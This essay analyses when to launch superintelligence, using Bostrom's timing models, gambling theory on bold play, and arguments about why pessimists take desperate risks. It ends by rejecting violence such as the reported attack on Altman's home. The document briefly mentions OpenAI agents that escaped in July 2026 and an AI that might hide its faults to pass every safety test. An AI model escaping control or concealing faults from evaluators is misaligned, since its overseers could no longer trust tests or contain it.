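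Never launching is different because the background risk keeps accumulating. At Ord's rate, humanity has a 93% chance of lasting a century without AI, which is better than the 80% from launching now. After a little over three centuries, the chance of survival has also fallen to 80%, and with a constant hazard it eventually falls toward zero. On that assumption, even an AI with a 99% chance of killing everyone would be better than a permanent ban. But if the other dangers would pass after a century anyway, a permanent ban would preserve the 93%. The case against a permanent ban therefore depends on guesses about the distant future, which the case for waiting ten years doesn't need.

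A short model on the Effective Altruism Forum, which Bostrom cites, works out when the waiting should end. Suppose safety research makes δ shrink at a steady rate r. Waiting slightly longer costs a fraction h of the chance of survival and raises the chance of a safe launch by a fraction rδ/(1 − δ). These are equal when

δ = h/(h + r)

People should wait to launch AI as long as another year of safety research would reduce the risk from AI by more than that year's background hazard. If the background hazard is 0.1% a year and research cuts the risk from AI by 10% a year, they should launch when that risk reaches about 1%, because another year of research would then reduce it by only about 0.1 percentage points.

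Someone who fears other losses besides human extinction will launch AI sooner. By the same formula, a government that sees a 1% chance each year of being destroyed in a nuclear war should launch AI once the risk from it falls to about 9%. A safety technique that cut the risk from 12% to 8% could then backfire, because this government might launch before more patient people had brought the risk down to 1%.

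### Bostrom's waiting times

Bostrom's timing model has the same structure, but the downside of waiting is that existing people die before they can benefit. He assumes that they die at a constant rate of 2.5% a year, which gives them an average of 40 more years. If safety research cuts the risk from AI by 10% a year, the best time to launch for them is when the risk has fallen to about 19%, which takes eight months if it starts at 20%. If humanity's survival were the only goal, and the background risk were Ord's, the best wait would be 32 years.

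The 2.5% annual death rate overstates the harm of short delays. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or about 0.8% of the world's population, while a 2.5% rate would mean 200 million. The two figures differ because most people alive today are young or middle-aged and will die decades from now, whereas a constant rate spreads their deaths evenly from the start. The table shows how much this matters when the risk from AI starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year.

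| What people lose by waiting | Yearly hazard | Launch when the risk from AI reaches | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity, at Ord's background risk | 0.07% | 0.7% | 32 years |
| Existing people, at today's death rate | 0.8% | 6% | 11 years |
| Existing people, in Bostrom's model | 2.5% | 19% | 8 months |

The 11-year wait is a little too long, because the death rate among people now alive will rise as they age. But even someone who cares only about them should wait closer to a decade than to eight months.

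Faster safety progress does not always justify a longer wait. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* includes results for a starting risk of 50%. If the risk falls by 1% a year, the best choice is to launch at once, because waiting achieves too little. If it falls by 10% a year, the best wait is 9.4 years. If it falls by 90% a year, the best wait is only 1.7 years, because by then safety work has removed most of the risk.

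Bostrom's other assumptions can make these dates earlier or later. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, a 3% discount rate lengthens the wait from eight months to 2.6 years, because the centuries that AI might add count for less while dying soon counts for nearly as much. If life after AI is also twice as good, people should launch at once, since waiting postpones the better life. Adding a γ of 0.26 raises the wait to 1.1 years.

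In that last version, the launch still carries a 17.9% chance of killing everyone, slightly more than the one-in-six chance of dying in a round of Russian roulette. If the risk starts at 50%, people wait 8.4 years and launch when it has fallen to 20.6%.

### Pausing at the threshold

These models assume that safety research proceeds at a constant pace. Bostrom expects it to go fastest just after developers have a system ready to deploy, because they can then study that system instead of guessing at its design from weaker ones. They could also use it to help with the research.

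In one of his scenarios, the risk falls at 70% a year for the first 0.3 years after that point, then at 25% for a year, 5% for five years, and 2% from then on. The risk nearly halves in the first 1.3 years, but the next five years reduce what is left by only 23%. A 1.3-year pause is therefore best if the risk starts at 20% or 50%, and a 6.3-year pause is best if it starts at 80%.

The same reasoning gives people a motive to hurry before the system is built. Suppose superintelligence is five years away, the risk is 20%, and safety research meanwhile reduces that risk by only 5% a year. People should then build the system immediately if they could, pause for 1.3 years, and launch it 3.7 years ahead of the original schedule. Bostrom's slogan for this is "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

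The short pause doesn't depend much on his inflated death rate. He also tries a version in which mortality drops to 0.07% a year as soon as the system exists. From a starting risk of 20%, the best pause is still 1.3 years, because the discount rate makes people impatient even when hardly anyone is dying. From a starting risk of 50%, however, it grows from 1.3 years to 6.3.

A more serious problem is that the model puts all the danger at launch, so developers in it can build a superintelligence and study it for years with no chance of catastrophe. In reality, they put the stake at risk when they first run the system. OpenAI's escaped agents were a small-scale example in July 2026. If testing is dangerous, reaching the threshold early is less attractive, and some of the safety research has to be done before then.

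Bostrom also models tests in which a system with a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe fails each test 30% of the time. The best plan is then to launch soon if the system keeps passing and to keep working on it if it doesn't, rather than to set a launch date in advance. Testing helps only if dangerous systems fail more often than safe ones. A system that hid its faults, as Alexander fears, might pass every test.

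Someone also has to be able to stop at the threshold. Bostrom prefers a pause in which the leading developer uses its lead to take extra precautions, because this needs no new authority and ends when a rival catches up. But he estimates present leads at a few months. Longer pauses require governments, and he lists many ways those could go wrong. For example, work might move to secret military programmes, or computing power might accumulate and cause a sudden jump when the pause ends. A temporary ban might also become permanent, since the people in charge will usually be healthy enough to prefer waiting a few more decades.

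Ord sees that last possibility differently. In an interview recorded in July 2026 (Wiblin 2026), he prefers a moratorium to a pause, because a pause implies that development will resume automatically, whereas society has to find a compelling reason to lift a moratorium. He grants that a moratorium might provoke a backlash, or leave many developers just below the threshold and ready to race. But he thinks it might also become normal and easier to maintain.

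They disagree partly because they are trying to protect different things. At Ord's background rate, waiting an extra century would reduce humanity's chance of survival by 7%. Nearly everyone now alive would also die before the wait ended, so on a person-affecting view it would be almost as bad as a permanent ban.

### Whose operation is it?

A heart patient risks her own life and can refuse. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom doesn't mention consent. Häggström concedes that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but he thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone launches superintelligence. He also doubts that people have the preferences the model assumes. He expects that an ordinary person would reject even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in return for living to 1,000.

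The AI researcher Jan Kulveit made a similar point in the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He argued that besides long and pleasant lives, existing people want their children to do well and the world not to end, and that a person-affecting view could count those wishes. Bostrom replied that concern for children favours waiting but concern for elderly parents favours hurrying, so the two roughly cancel. This answers only part of the objection, because people also wish for humanity to continue, and no comparable wish favours hurrying. Bostrom accepted that a fuller analysis would have to include that wish.

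He also replied that one can analyse a patient's options without deciding for her. That is reasonable, but everyone has to share one launch date, so the advice can't be tailored to each person as a surgeon's can. Bostrom points out that the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so they should want an earlier launch than the young and comfortable. He adds that giving priority to the worst-off would bring the date forward. A healthy teenager might reasonably object that she is being asked to risk 60 years of her life for someone else's benefit.

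In the sharpest exchange, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, called indifference to future people "deeply sociopathic" as a basis for public decisions. He argued that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have gambled everything on slim chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. Bostrom answered that he gives the person-affecting view some weight alongside others but doesn't endorse it as the whole truth, and that philosophers often work out what a single view implies. He also observed that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on future generations. Habryka agreed that governments care less about future people, but thought this was far from indifference to extinction.

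One commenter tested how much the omission matters by rerunning the model for people who would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the wait grows from eight months to 11 years. By then the risk from AI is about 6%, and existing people can expect another 1,008 years of life instead of 1,120. So a person-affecting view favors an early launch only if it gives almost no weight to future generations.

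The same commenter also noticed that the go/no-go calculation treats two different bargains as equal. In one, everybody has a 97% chance of dying together and a 3% chance of living for 1,400 years together. In the other, 97% of people certainly die and the rest live for 1,400 years. Most people would find the second bargain monstrous, but it guarantees survivors who could have descendants. Bostrom replied that the model shows only what happens to life expectancy and doesn't make a 97% risk acceptable. He added that deliberately killing a random part of the population may be worse than allowing a technology to go ahead, even if the expected results are the same. His first point is correct, but it also means that the 97% figure is a weak argument for launching.

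Others complained that the paper omits alternatives, such as slowing ageing without superintelligence, in which case far fewer people would die during the wait. Bostrom agrees that it might make sense to launch in 50 years' time if people were confident that medicine would slow age-related decline by 90% within five years, but he never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is. One reader also objected that death is the worst outcome in the model, even though a few people who controlled a superintelligence might use it to keep everyone else in permanent servitude.

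Bostrom writes that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. Kulveit predicted that people would still cite it as a general case for acceleration, and Bostrom conceded that this was plausible. Jack Clark (2026), one of Anthropic's founders, summarized the paper in issue 445 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, under the heading "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it".

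### An extra year or two

Häggström worried that the paper would encourage Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whom he already thought too eager to press ahead. But in September 2026, Amodei called for slowing AI development to gain an extra year or two.

A two-year delay at Ord's background rate would lower humanity's chance of survival by about 0.15%. If a successful AI would have ended ordinary deaths as soon as it arrived, about 124 million existing people, or 1.6% of the world's population, would also die during the delay. This assumption favors hurrying, since new treatments would take time to develop and to reach everyone. The table shows how much a two-year delay must reduce the risk from AI to be worthwhile, first for humanity's survival and then for existing people.

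| Risk from AI now | Must fall below, for humanity's survival | Must fall below, for existing people |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 19.9% | 18.7% |
| 10% | 9.9% | 8.6% |
| 2% | 1.9% | 0.5% |
| 1% | 0.9% | No reduction is enough |

At a risk of 10% or 20%, even people who care only about those now alive should accept the delay if it does a modest amount of good. If the risk is 20%, safety research would have to reduce it by about 3% a year to justify the delay to them, while a reduction of only 0.3% a year would be enough for people whose aim is humanity's survival. The two groups disagree when the risk is already low. At 1%, more people would die of ordinary causes during a two-year delay than the AI would be expected to kill without it, even if the delay made the AI perfectly safe.

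So someone who opposes Amodei's delay on behalf of the sick and the elderly must also believe that AI is already fairly safe, or that two years would achieve almost nothing. The second belief could be true if the delay only let less careful developers catch up, since the risk from AI might then not fall at all. Bostrom's reasons for pausing late also apply, because two years spent studying a finished system might achieve more than two years spent waiting for one. His pause of 1.3 years is about as long as Amodei's, so they may disagree more about when to pause than about how long.

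### Growing out of danger

Another argument against delay doesn't depend on a person-affecting view. Bostrom summarizes a 2020 paper by Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later developed its argument with the economist Philip Trammell. The argument is that humanity may be in a "time of perils", advanced enough to build doomsday weapons but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection against them. As people get richer, they value staying alive more relative to consumption, as in Jones's model, so they spend a larger share of their income on safety. Faster growth would bring that spending sooner, so it could improve humanity's long-run chance of survival even if it made the next few years more dangerous.

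Suppose the dangerous period lasts a century, with a hazard of 0.2% a year, and humanity is safe afterwards. Its chance of survival is then 82%. If growth were twice as fast, so that humanity passed through the same stages in 50 years, the chance would be 90%. If the faster pace also raised the yearly hazard by half, to 0.3%, the chance would still be 86%. If it doubled the hazard, the gain would disappear.

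Faster growth reduces the total danger only if the danger depends on how long people spend at each stage. Nuclear arsenals are like this, since each year with them brings another chance of war. If the danger instead comes from each new invention, as in the example of a century of progress compressed into a decade, speed doesn't reduce the total. The dangerous period also has to end, which requires that people spend their new wealth on safety and that the spending works. If the hazard keeps rising with technology whatever they spend, faster growth only brings the worst years closer. Some safety measures, such as negotiating and verifying treaties, also take time as well as money, so they don't speed up in proportion to wealth.

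AI would speed up growth but also bring a large danger of its own. In the example, halving the dangerous period raises the chance of survival from 82% to 90%, so an AI that did this would justify a one-off extinction risk of up to 9.5%, compared with never building it. If waiting a few years would make the AI much safer, building it later could be better than building it now or never building it.

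## When a high-variance strategy is the better bet

A bad bet can be worth taking if refusing it is dangerous enough. Shepp (2009) describes a gambler who owes the mafia money and will die unless she repays it in full. She can raise the rest only at a casino where the odds are against her. The example comes from Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage, whose 1965 book *How to Gamble If You Must* proves that she should stake everything she has on each bet, or just enough to reach her target if that is less. They called this strategy bold play. It is high-variance, meaning that it makes both very good and very bad outcomes more likely than its alternatives do, and it is the opposite of Kelly's advice for favourable games.

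### Bold and timid play

Siegrist, in *How to Gamble If You Must*, an article named after the book, compares bold play with timid play, in which the gambler bets $1 at a time until she reaches her target or goes broke. Suppose that she wins each even-money bet with probability p and loses it with probability q = 1 − p. Let f(x) be her chance of reaching the target when she has x dollars. After one bet she has either x + 1 or x − 1, so

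f(x) = p f(x + 1) + q f(x − 1)

Because p + q = 1, this rearranges to

f(x + 1) − f(x) = (q/p) × [f(x) − f(x − 1)]

Each extra dollar therefore improves her chance by q/p times as much as the dollar before it did. Her chance is 0 when she has nothing and 1 when she reaches the target, a. Adding up the improvements as a geometric series gives the gambler's-ruin formula:

f(x) = ((q/p)ˣ − 1) / ((q/p)ᵃ − 1)

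If the coin is fair, every dollar adds the same amount and the chance is simply x/a.

Suppose she has $10 and needs $20. The formula simplifies to 1/(1 + (q/p)¹⁰). For larger bets, she can count her money in units of the stake, so with $5 bets she has 2 units and needs 4.

| Stake on each bet | Chance of reaching $20 if p = 0.4 | If p = 0.6 | Average number of bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 1.7% | 98.3% | 48 |
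| $2 | 11.6% | 88.4% | 19 |
| $5 | 30.8% | 69.2% | 3.8 |
| $10 | 40% | 60% | 1 |

When p is 0.4, she loses an average of 20 cents for every dollar she stakes. One $10 bet costs her $2 on average, which leaves an expected $8, or a 40% chance of $20. With $1 bets, she stakes about $48 in total before the game ends, which costs her $9.66 on average and leaves an expected 34 cents, or a 1.7% chance of $20. Bold play works because it exposes as little money as possible to the casino's advantage. When p is 0.6, she has the advantage, so she benefits from staking more in total through many small bets. If there is no minimum bet, she can bring her chance of reaching $20 as close to 100% as she likes by making her bets smaller.

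Frederick Smith, the founder of FedEx, is supposed to have saved his company with a gamble of this kind. The company owed $24,000 for fuel, and he took its last $5,000 to Las Vegas and won enough at blackjack to pay. If we treat blackjack as an even-money game that he won 49% of the time, bold play gave him about a 20% chance of reaching $24,000. If he had bet $100 at a time, his chance would have been about 1 in 2,300.

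In bold play, a gambler who has more than she needs to stake to reach her target stakes only what she needs. With $15 and a target of $20, she stakes $5, so if she loses she still has $10 for another try. At p = 0.4, this gives her a 64% chance of reaching the target. Siegrist also shows that infinitely many other strategies do equally well. With $12, for instance, she can stake the $8 she needs at once, or she can gamble with the $2 she has above $10 and stake the $10 only if she loses the $2. Her chance is 46.5% either way.

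A limit on stakes can make bold play a mistake, as Heath, Pruitt and Sudderth found in *Subfair red-and-black with a limit*. Schweinsberg (2004) extends their result and explains the reason in *Improving on bold play when the gambler is restricted*. Suppose the gambler has $49, needs $100, and may stake at most $30. If she stakes $30 and loses, three straight wins take her from $19 to only $98. If she stakes $29 and loses, three straight wins take her from $20 to $100. When her chance of winning each bet is low enough, the smaller stake is better. Schweinsberg also cites a proof by Dubins that bold play need not be best if the odds depend on how much money the gambler has.

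### When only a target matters

A losing game can be worth playing if money has threshold value to the gambler, meaning that all that matters is whether she reaches her target. This gambler plays because she will die if she falls short, whether she has $19 or $0. If she valued every dollar equally, she would stay out of the casino, because every bet lowers her expected wealth. She would also stay out if she had log utility.

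The same threshold makes her cautious once she has passed it. If she owes $20 and has $25, she has no reason to risk more than $5, even at good odds. The pass mark in an exam has a similar effect. Suppose a student who revises every topic can expect a mark of 40, with a standard deviation of 5, while one who gambles on a few topics can expect 35, with a standard deviation of 20. If marks follow a bell curve and the pass mark is 50, the steady student has a 2% chance of passing and the gambler has a 23% chance. If the pass mark is 30, their chances are 98% and 60%. Despite its lower average, the gamble is the better plan for a student who would otherwise probably fail.

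So the case for variance depends on the drift, meaning where things are heading without a gamble, and on whether value has a threshold.

### One round left

Larger bets can also make sense when time is short. *How to Gamble If You're in a Hurry* (Ekhad and Zeilberger, 2011) considers a gambler who has an impatient loan shark and wants to turn $100 into $200. She wins 60% of her bets. With $1 bets she is practically certain to succeed, but needs about 500 rounds on average. If she stakes roughly a tenth of her money each time, she succeeds 99.99% of the time and needs about 45 rounds.

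If the loan shark gives her only T rounds, her best chance with i dollars comes from trying every possible stake s and taking the largest value of

p f(i + s, T − 1) + q f(i − s, T − 1)

Her chance of success is 1 if she has reached the target and 0 if time runs out first, so she can work backward from the last round. The table gives the results for a gambler who has half of what she needs, wins 60% of her bets, and can divide her money as finely as she likes.

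| Rounds left | Best first stake, as a share of her money | Chance of reaching the target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 60% |
| 3 | 50% | 65% |
| 11 | 25% | 75% |
| 101 | 8% | 98% |

A gambler with favourable odds can let her advantage build up through small bets if many rounds remain, but if only one is left, she has to stake everything despite those odds.

But this is true only because she has a debt to pay. Betting on the same coin, a person with log utility stakes 20% of her money whether she has one round left or a thousand, and someone who needs only what she already has stakes nothing. So if civilization faces only one risk of ruin, the argument that repeated risks will eventually destroy it doesn't apply, and neither does Kelly's theorem about getting ahead in the long run, but that is no reason to accept the risk. Extinction would be just as great a loss, and the decision depends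 on the odds and on what people would have if they refused.

### Whose default is doom?

Human survival is a threshold in one respect, since an attempt to control AI that narrowly fails could kill everyone as surely as one that fails badly. Suppose a drastic plan would give humanity a 20% chance of surviving. Someone who thinks the chance is 5% without the plan should favour it, and someone who thinks the chance is 80% without it should be appalled by it, even if both have the same attitude to risk.

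People in the startup world similarly distinguish between "default alive" and "default dead" companies, depending on whether they will become profitable before their money runs out. Default-dead companies are supposed to take wild chances. But a company's founders can lose only the company, and other companies will carry on without it. If several AI companies each gamble with extinction, humanity survives only if every gamble succeeds.

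Pessimists can also reach opposite conclusions about AI, depending on which disaster they expect. Someone who expects nuclear war or engineered pandemics to destroy civilization may see AI as the long shot that could save it. Someone who expects AI to destroy civilization will want to stop AI, and may consider drastic ways to do so.

Both need to compare their gamble with the best alternative. In *doom as a bad method not a utopia trade off*, Katja Grace of AI Impacts criticizes people who weigh a 10% chance of extinction against a 30% chance of utopia and conclude that AI is worth the risk. She compares them to someone who drives to a new job at 200 miles an hour because a 10% chance of a fatal crash seems worth a 30% chance that the job will transform her life. The driver should compare that speed with a normal one, which would get her to the same job.

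One commenter on the post inferred that pessimists should be more willing to accept a risky plan, while optimists should wait because better plans will probably turn up. Another pointed out that speeding makes sense if the driver would otherwise die of old age on the way, as Bostrom's patients would. On worldspiritsockpuppet, Grace's blog, a reader replied that no route to advanced AI resembles driving at a normal speed. He thought a pause might hand the lead to a less responsible developer, and that even unusually thoughtful policies might only halve the risk. But if a route with half the risk led to the same place, it would still be much better than the present one, which is Grace's point.

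### Why pessimists feel drawn to risk

Scott Garrabrant defends Kelly betting even for a single round. He thinks people worried about AI have talked themselves out of a natural and healthy caution, and he gives four reasons for this and replies to each.

One reason people give for choosing a high-variance strategy is that they think few rounds remain. If the world is about to end, or if one approaching event will decide how good the whole future is, long-run growth seems irrelevant. There is also less time to benefit from exploring new options, and less reason to cooperate, since people often betray their partners in the last round of a repeated game. Garrabrant replies with his argument that a bettor should be fair to her potential selves, which applies even to a single bet. He also warns that people have practised caution all their lives and will probably do worse if they switch to an unfamiliar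 way of deciding when the stakes are highest. This warning seems the stronger reply, because it doesn't depend on his view of fairness.

Another reason to choose the high-variance strategy is that the stakes are astronomical. Suppose someone cares about the total value in a vast number of worlds and can affect only one of them. Like the small donor, she can barely change the total, so even with log utility she should act as if risk-neutral. Garrabrant's reply resembles the one about donors who all bet on the same coin. If people in the other worlds reason as she does, she is in effect deciding for them too, and their combined stake isn't small. He concedes that this reply fails if outcomes in different worlds are largely independent. Someone who cares only about this Earth can't use the argument for risk neutrality, because a gamble with extinction risks all the value she is trying to protect.

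Garrabrant also blames expected utility theory. Its defenders warn that people who violate its conditions can accept a set of bets that together guarantee a loss. He thinks this warning leads people to distrust cautious instincts they can't justify within the theory, and he replies that rationality doesn't require a utility function. People can defend caution without giving up utility functions, because anyone with a γ above zero can maximize expected utility and still dislike risk.

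The last reason to choose a high-variance strategy is that failure seems likely, so people want to take whatever chance they have of winning, as a gambler in debt does. Garrabrant answers that if this gloomy view is right, humanity will probably lose whatever anyone does, so its best hope is that the view is wrong. In that case, people who wrongly believed failure was likely could do great damage by acting boldly.

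### If the pessimist is wrong

Suppose a pessimist thinks humanity has a 1% chance of surviving AI if she and her allies continue with careful work, and a 3% chance with a drastic scheme. But she admits a 10% probability that she has misjudged the situation. In that case, careful work would give a 90% chance of survival, while her scheme would cut the chance to 60% by wrecking the cooperation that careful work depends on.

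| | Careful work | Drastic scheme |
|---|---|---|
| If she is right (90% likely) | 1% | 3% |
| If she is wrong (10% likely) | 90% | 60% |
| Overall chance of survival | 9.9% | 8.7% |

If she were certain of her view, she would expect the scheme to triple humanity's chance of survival. With a modest doubt, she should reject it, because more than nine-tenths of the overall chance of survival under careful work comes from the possibility that she is wrong, and the scheme would lower the chance of survival in that case.

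The scheme gains 2 percentage points if she is right and loses 30 if she is wrong. The formula for a single gamble in Jones's model also applies here, so she should reject the scheme if her probability of being wrong is above 2/(2 + 30), or 6.25%.

Doubt doesn't always favour caution. If the scheme raised the chance of survival from 1% to 10% in the gloomy case, the threshold would be 23%, so with a 10% doubt she should go ahead. Garrabrant's reply is strongest against people who think almost nothing can help, because their schemes would achieve little if they are right. It is weaker against someone who has found a plan that would probably work.

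The person making the estimate may also be wrong that her scheme helps. If she is right about the danger but the scheme does nothing to reduce it, the scheme no longer gains anything in any cell of the table, and even the slightest doubt about her pessimism makes it a bad choice.

### Dying with dignity

Eliezer Yudkowsky is more pessimistic than almost anyone else in the debate, and he also warns against desperate measures. On 1 April 2022 he published a post announcing "death with dignity" as the new strategy of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded. The announcement was partly a joke, but the argument was serious. He thought humanity would almost certainly fail to align AI, and suggested that people who found this demoralizing should aim to help humanity die with a little more dignity. He measured dignity by the logarithm of humanity's odds of survival.

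The odds are the chance of survival divided by the chance of extinction, and each doubling of the odds adds one bit of dignity. Raising the chance of survival from 0.01% to 0.02% adds about one bit, and so does raising it from 50% to 67%. The second improvement saves over 1,600 times as many lives in expectation, so log-odds are a poor measure of how much good a project does. They are useful for morale, because someone who can only slightly raise a tiny probability can still see progress.

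Log-odds rise with probability, so both rank two plans in the same order if each plan has a single overall chance of success. The order can change if someone averages log-odds across different beliefs. In the example, careful work averages −5.6 bits and the drastic scheme −4.5, so the scheme looks better even though it lowers the overall chance of survival. Averaging the probabilities before taking the logarithm avoids this error.

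Yudkowsky rejects the idea that people in a hopeless position should act as though an unlikely scheme will work. Even if staking everything on one improbable assumption made sense, he argues, doing it twice would not, and people who start usually lose count of their assumptions. Three independent assumptions that each have a 10% chance of being true have only a 0.1% chance of all being true. He also expects that a scheme that looks fairly promising in theory will almost never work, because AI is an unprecedented field where most surprises are bad. People who dismiss every objection by saying that everyone is doomed anyway will tend to choose harmful schemes.

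Yudkowsky still hopes to be wrong, but he doesn't claim to know how. In the earlier *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, he said that people could prepare for an unknown miracle by doing as well as possible in the situation they actually expect. They would then have the skills and trust to use an unexpected opportunity, unlike someone who had spent her resources on one specific miracle or lied to win support. Garrabrant's reply is similar. Both think that humanity's best chance is that the pessimist's own view is mistaken somewhere, and that people should avoid ruining that chance.

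Ladish, in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, agrees with the strategy but finds the slogan depressing. He prefers "play to your outs", an expression from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A player who is far behind will usually lose if she only tries to limit the damage, so she should work out which cards could still save her and play as though one of them will come. Ladish warns that this doesn't mean settling on one clever scheme, because people have to find real outs before they can play to them. He adds that most crazy or violent plans are unlikely to work.

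His warning only partly addresses a weakness in the comparison. A Magic player knows what is in her deck and can be sure that she is losing, and if her gamble fails, she loses only a game she would have lost anyway. A pessimist about AI doesn't know how bad the position is or which actions would improve it, and if she is mistaken, other people will suffer most of the harm.

### Desperate measures in practice

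In April 2026, police arrested a 20-year-old man accused of throwing an incendiary device at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Duffy (2026), in *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly*, reports that the suspect had spent time in online forums about AI risk, including one run by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause in development. PauseAI condemned the attack and said he was not a formal member. Abrams (2026), in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence*, argues that people who believe an apocalypse is near become more willing to take risks and to support extreme acts. She also cites a poll in which nearly 40% of Americans said they were living in the end times, and hardly any of them attack anyone, so the belief can't be enough by itself to make someone violent.

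The theory of bold play doesn't support such an attack. Dubins and Savage's gambler stakes everything because no other strategy gives her a better chance of reaching her target. An act that lowers the chance of success on the pessimist's own view fails that test, however desperate it is. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks AI will probably kill everyone, wrote after the attack that political violence is always immoral and that nothing does more harm to the cause of those who commit it.

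Yudkowsky and his colleagues have mostly turned to persuasion. MIRI announced in 2024 that policy and communications would probably take priority over its research. In September 2026, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien marked the anniversary of Yudkowsky and Soares's bestselling book by giving away a thousand copies (*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, 2026). The worldwide halt to AI development that they want would be drastic, and could be a serious mistake if they have misjudged the danger. But they can't impose it without first convincing governments and voters, which gives other people a chance to find the mistake.
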